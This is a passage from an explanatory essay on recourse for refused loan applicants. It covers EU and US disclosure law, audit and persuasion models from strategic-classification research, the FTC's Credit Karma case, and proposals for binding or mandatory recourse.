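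The judgment also suggests that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the applicant in the loan example lived in Austria and had the same figures in euros, the bank could tell her that it would have approved her with debts of €8,000. But it could instead tell her that she would have qualified with an income of €52,000, even if she couldn't earn that much. Her right is to understand a past decision, so the bank doesn't have to choose a change she can make, or use the same rule when she applies again.

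If a company argues that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant can see.

The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) deals more directly with loans. Its rules apply through national laws from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a credit check involves automated processing, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give her point of view, and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive doesn't limit these rights to decisions that a computer makes alone. If the bank refuses her, it must tell her about the automated processing and how to contest the decision. Where appropriate, it must also refer her to a debt advice service. An adviser could help her plan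 her repayments, but might not know that €6,000 was the amount she needed to repay.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for borrowers. Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 depends on that classification, so an applicant can't safely count on it before then.

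| Law | Reasons | Review | Recommendation | Acceptance on completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Principal reasons | No | No | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The data used | Correction of data | No | No |
| GDPR | How the bank used her data | Yes, if the decision is fully automated | No, but a counterfactual explanation may satisfy the law | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation of the credit check | Yes, if it involves automated processing | No, but possible referral to debt advice | No |
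| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No | No |

If the applicant really does owe €14,000, a review may simply confirm the refusal.

### Auditing what applicants report

A bank might voluntarily give more recommendations if misreporting posed less risk to it. In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023), Andrew Estornell and colleagues study a bank that can check a limited number of applications and announces in advance how it will choose them. An applicant who fails a check is refused the loan and pays a fine.

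Suppose approval is worth u to an applicant, improving enough to qualify costs c, the fine is C and the chance of an audit is α. Her expected payoffs are

- improve: u − c
- misreport: u − α × (u + C)

The applicant prefers improving if its cost, c, is no more than α × (u + C), where α is the share of approved applications the bank audits, u is the value of approval and C is the fine. If approval is worth 1 and improvement costs 0.6, the bank must audit at least 60% of approved applications with no fine, 30% with a fine of 1 and 20% with a fine of 2.

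Estornell and colleagues prove that the bank does best by auditing every approved application with equal probability. If it checked only people who reported debts of exactly $8,000, others would lie and report $7,000. With a fixed fine, equal auditing produces both the highest profit for the bank and the largest share of people who prefer improving to lying. The bank doesn't need to know how hard it is for each applicant to improve. The researchers also find that a bank may gain by spending part of its audit budget on subsidies for improvement.

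But more honesty doesn't necessarily make applicants better off. The paper proves that their average welfare falls as the audit budget or the fine rises. In the example, an applicant who could lie without risk would get a value of 1. With a 30% chance of an audit, she improves instead and keeps only 0.4. Someone who can't afford to improve would still lie, because her expected payoff is 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. The bank would have to audit half of approved applications to remove that incentive. However, the model leaves out the harm of taking a loan one can't repay, so audits may hurt some people less than it implies.

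Simulations with data on income, law students and two kinds of credit gave similar results. As audits increased, total fines first rose and then fell. A moderate number of audits caught many people lying without deterring them, while a large number deterred most people from lying. The bank's results improved as more people chose recourse.

These results assume that applicants know the model and that audits never make mistakes. Chen and colleagues object that real audits can punish honest people. Suppose a bank approves 1,000 honest applicants, audits 300 and wrongly fails 2% of those audited. Six people would lose their loans and pay a fine. The bank could protect them by dropping the fine, but it would have to audit twice as many people to have the same effect on the applicant in the example. Chen and colleagues also point out that the audit paper assumes universal recourse. The paper shows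 how audits could make honest improvement more attractive once people know their options, but it doesn't show that a bank would tell people what those options are.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), an earlier paper by Estornell and two of the same co-authors, found a simple best audit policy when everyone above a threshold is accepted. Finding a good policy is much harder when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. Even deciding whether any policy could make everyone truthful can then be computationally hard with only two applicants.

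### Advice designed to persuade

A bank can also use recommendations to influence applicants without revealing its rule. In the persuasion model that Harris and colleagues study, the bank announces in advance how it will choose its advice.

Their example has one applicant who can pay off debt or do nothing. She doesn't know the bank's threshold, so she can't tell whether paying would make the difference, whether her score is too low for it to help, or whether she would be approved anyway. The bank wants her to pay in all three cases. It always recommends payment when that would make the difference, and recommends it with probability q in the other two cases. The highest q at which she still has reason to follow the advice is

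q = π × (2 − c) / (c × (1 − π))

or 1 if the formula gives more. Here π is the chance that paying makes the difference and c is what it costs her. The 2 appears because approval is worth +1 and refusal −1.

Suppose π is 30% and c is 1, so q is about 43%. The bank then recommends payment in the 30% of cases where it would make the difference and in another 30% where it wouldn't. An applicant who gets the advice knows paying has a 50% chance of making the difference. Her expected benefit is 0.5 × 2 = 1, just enough to cover the cost.

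| What the bank reveals | How often she pays off debt | Her average gain compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| The whole rule | 30% | 0.3 |
| Persuasive recommendations | 60% | 0 |

The bank gets twice as many repayments as it would by publishing the rule, but the applicant loses all the benefit of knowing it. Harris and colleagues prove that, on average, she is never worse off than with no information. They don't claim that she does as well as she would with full information, and here she doesn't.

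A test of the approach used data on 9,282 home equity credit customers, with invented actions and costs. The approach benefited the bank more than revealing everything or nothing about its model, and this advantage grew when applicants knew less about the model. A bank that benefits in this way has a reason not to tell applicants more.

In the model, the applicant gets advice before the bank decides. If the bank had already refused her under the same rule, it wouldn't approve her anyway, so every recommendation that made no difference would go to someone the bank was going to refuse again.

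The method also works only if the applicant trusts the bank to follow its announced policy. If the bank recommended payment in every case, she would learn nothing from the advice. She would expect a benefit of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 at a cost of 1, so she would ignore the recommendation. To make its advice worth following, the bank must commit to its policy before it learns which recommendation would suit it best.

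### When "pre-approved" applicants are refused

In September 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Credit Karma, a website that shows people offers from lenders. The FTC alleged that the company had told users they were "pre-approved" for credit cards when many were not. Lenders refused nearly a third of those who received and applied for these offers. These users wasted time, and some also damaged their credit scores, because lenders check an applicant's credit record and too many checks can lower the score.

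According to the FTC, Credit Karma knew from testing that people were more likely to click on an offer when told they were pre-approved than when told they had excellent odds. The company agreed to pay $3 million and stop making deceptive claims about approval. The FTC finalized the order in January 2023.

Credit Karma hadn't told these users to change anything in order to qualify, so this was not a case of recourse. But the same law on deceptive claims could apply to a bank that told an applicant to pay off $6,000 and falsely promised to approve her. This protection has limits. The FTC obtained money for the users, not the credit cards they had applied for, and a company can avoid making a false promise by promising less, as Apple does when it warns that completing its programme doesn't guarantee approval.

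### A promise with an expiry date

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested a stronger arrangement, in which a decision-maker could agree by contract to give someone the result they wanted if they met the terms of a counterfactual explanation within a set period. In the loan example, the bank might promise to approve the applicant if she reduced her debts to $8,000 within a year and still earned at least $40,000. If she did, the bank would have to apply the old threshold of 12 even if it had raised the threshold for everyone else.

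American law already imposes a similar duty for some advertised loans. When a lender uses credit bureau records to choose people for an unsolicited offer, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to make a "firm offer". The lender must honour the offer if the person still meets the criteria it used to select them and any other criteria it set in advance. The rule doesn't help someone who has yet to qualify, but it shows that lenders can keep to earlier criteria for one group while changing them for others.

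Ordinary offers give applicants less protection. A bank may refuse the loan an applicant wanted and make a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, but according to the CFPB, Regulation B doesn't require the bank to keep that offer open for any particular length of time.

A promise to apply the old rule costs the bank little if borrowers have become only slightly riskier, but a recession could make it expensive. Suppose 40 people meet the requirement, each repaid loan earns the bank 1, and each default costs it 1. If their chance of repaying has fallen to 35%, the bank loses an average of 0.3 per loan, or 12 in total. The bank could limit this risk by restricting the number of promises or the size of the loans.

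The bank could also reserve the right to withdraw in a recession, but that would return much of the risk to the applicant. If the bank alone could decide when the economy was bad enough, she would have little more than a statement of its current intentions. She could rely more on a clause tied to a published figure, such as an unemployment rate above 8%, because the bank couldn't invoke it whenever it liked.

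The law limits what a lender can promise. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a bank may lend only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. A European bank therefore couldn't promise to lend to her regardless of her future finances. But it could promise not to refuse her merely because it had raised its threshold, as long as she still passed the affordability check.

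### Should recourse be mandatory?

People's need to plan their lives is one reason for a legal duty. Another is that lenders may have too little incentive to offer recourse. An applicant who pays off $6,000 of debt on a bank's advice saves interest and becomes a safer customer for every lender, so the bank gets only part of the benefit. Competition may not correct this, because few people choose a bank by how it treats the applicants it refuses.

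Olckers and Walsh leave a full analysis of mandatory recourse to later work, but mention that a regulator might require a minimum level of access to recourse and limit how demanding it can be. They expect firms to respond, perhaps by changing their models, screening applicants more strictly at the start or shifting the costs elsewhere.

The loan example shows how a limit on requirements could backfire. The lender would ask some applicants to repay up to $2,800, and would make offers to people whose probability of being profitable was as low as 0.362. If a regulator limited the requirement to $2,000, an applicant with a probability of 0.5 would benefit, because her chance of completing the requirement would rise from 19% to 28%. But easier requirements deter fewer unprofitable applicants and produce less improvement, so the lender would stop making offers to anyone below about 0.444. People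 between 0.362 and 0.444 would lose their only way to get a loan.

On its own, a duty to make everyone an offer would be easy to evade. In the same example, nobody would repay more than $5,000 to get the loan, so the lender could comply by asking its least promising applicants to repay $6,000. If the regulator also imposed the $2,000 limit, the lender would expect to lose about 0.1 on each applicant at 0.3. It might then charge other borrowers more to recover the loss, or try to stop such people from applying.

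A bank might try to avoid a duty to provide recourse by encouraging people to make an informal enquiry first and turning them away before they apply. The CFPB already distinguishes enquiries from applications for the purpose of refusal notices. If a bank tells someone which loans she could qualify for and how to apply, it can treat her request as an enquiry. If it assesses her information, decides not to approve her and tells her so, it has refused an application. A law on mandatory recourse would need a similar rule.

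A mandate could also affect people the bank would otherwise have accepted. Olckers and Walsh therefore recommend looking at who gains and loses on either side of the old acceptance threshold. If a regulator counted only offers of recourse, a bank could improve its record by refusing good applicants and offering them recourse. But a bank that had to offer everyone a feasible route to acceptance might respond more helpfully, by choosing a model that left fewer people without one.

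A narrower law could require disclosure without requiring the bank to set new conditions. The bank would have to tell each refused applicant about at least one feasible change that would let them meet its existing standard, or state that it had found none, and say how long it would apply that standard. The law could exempt features that the bank can't verify, since advice about these is most useful to people who misreport. In the loan example, the bank could check the applicant's debts and already approves anyone who scores 12, so it could tell her about the $6,000 without relaxing its standard.

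Where places are limited, the law could instead require an honest estimate of the applicant's chances. In either case, a regulator could check compliance by randomly sampling refused applicants, including those who got no recommendation, and tracking what happened when they reapplied.
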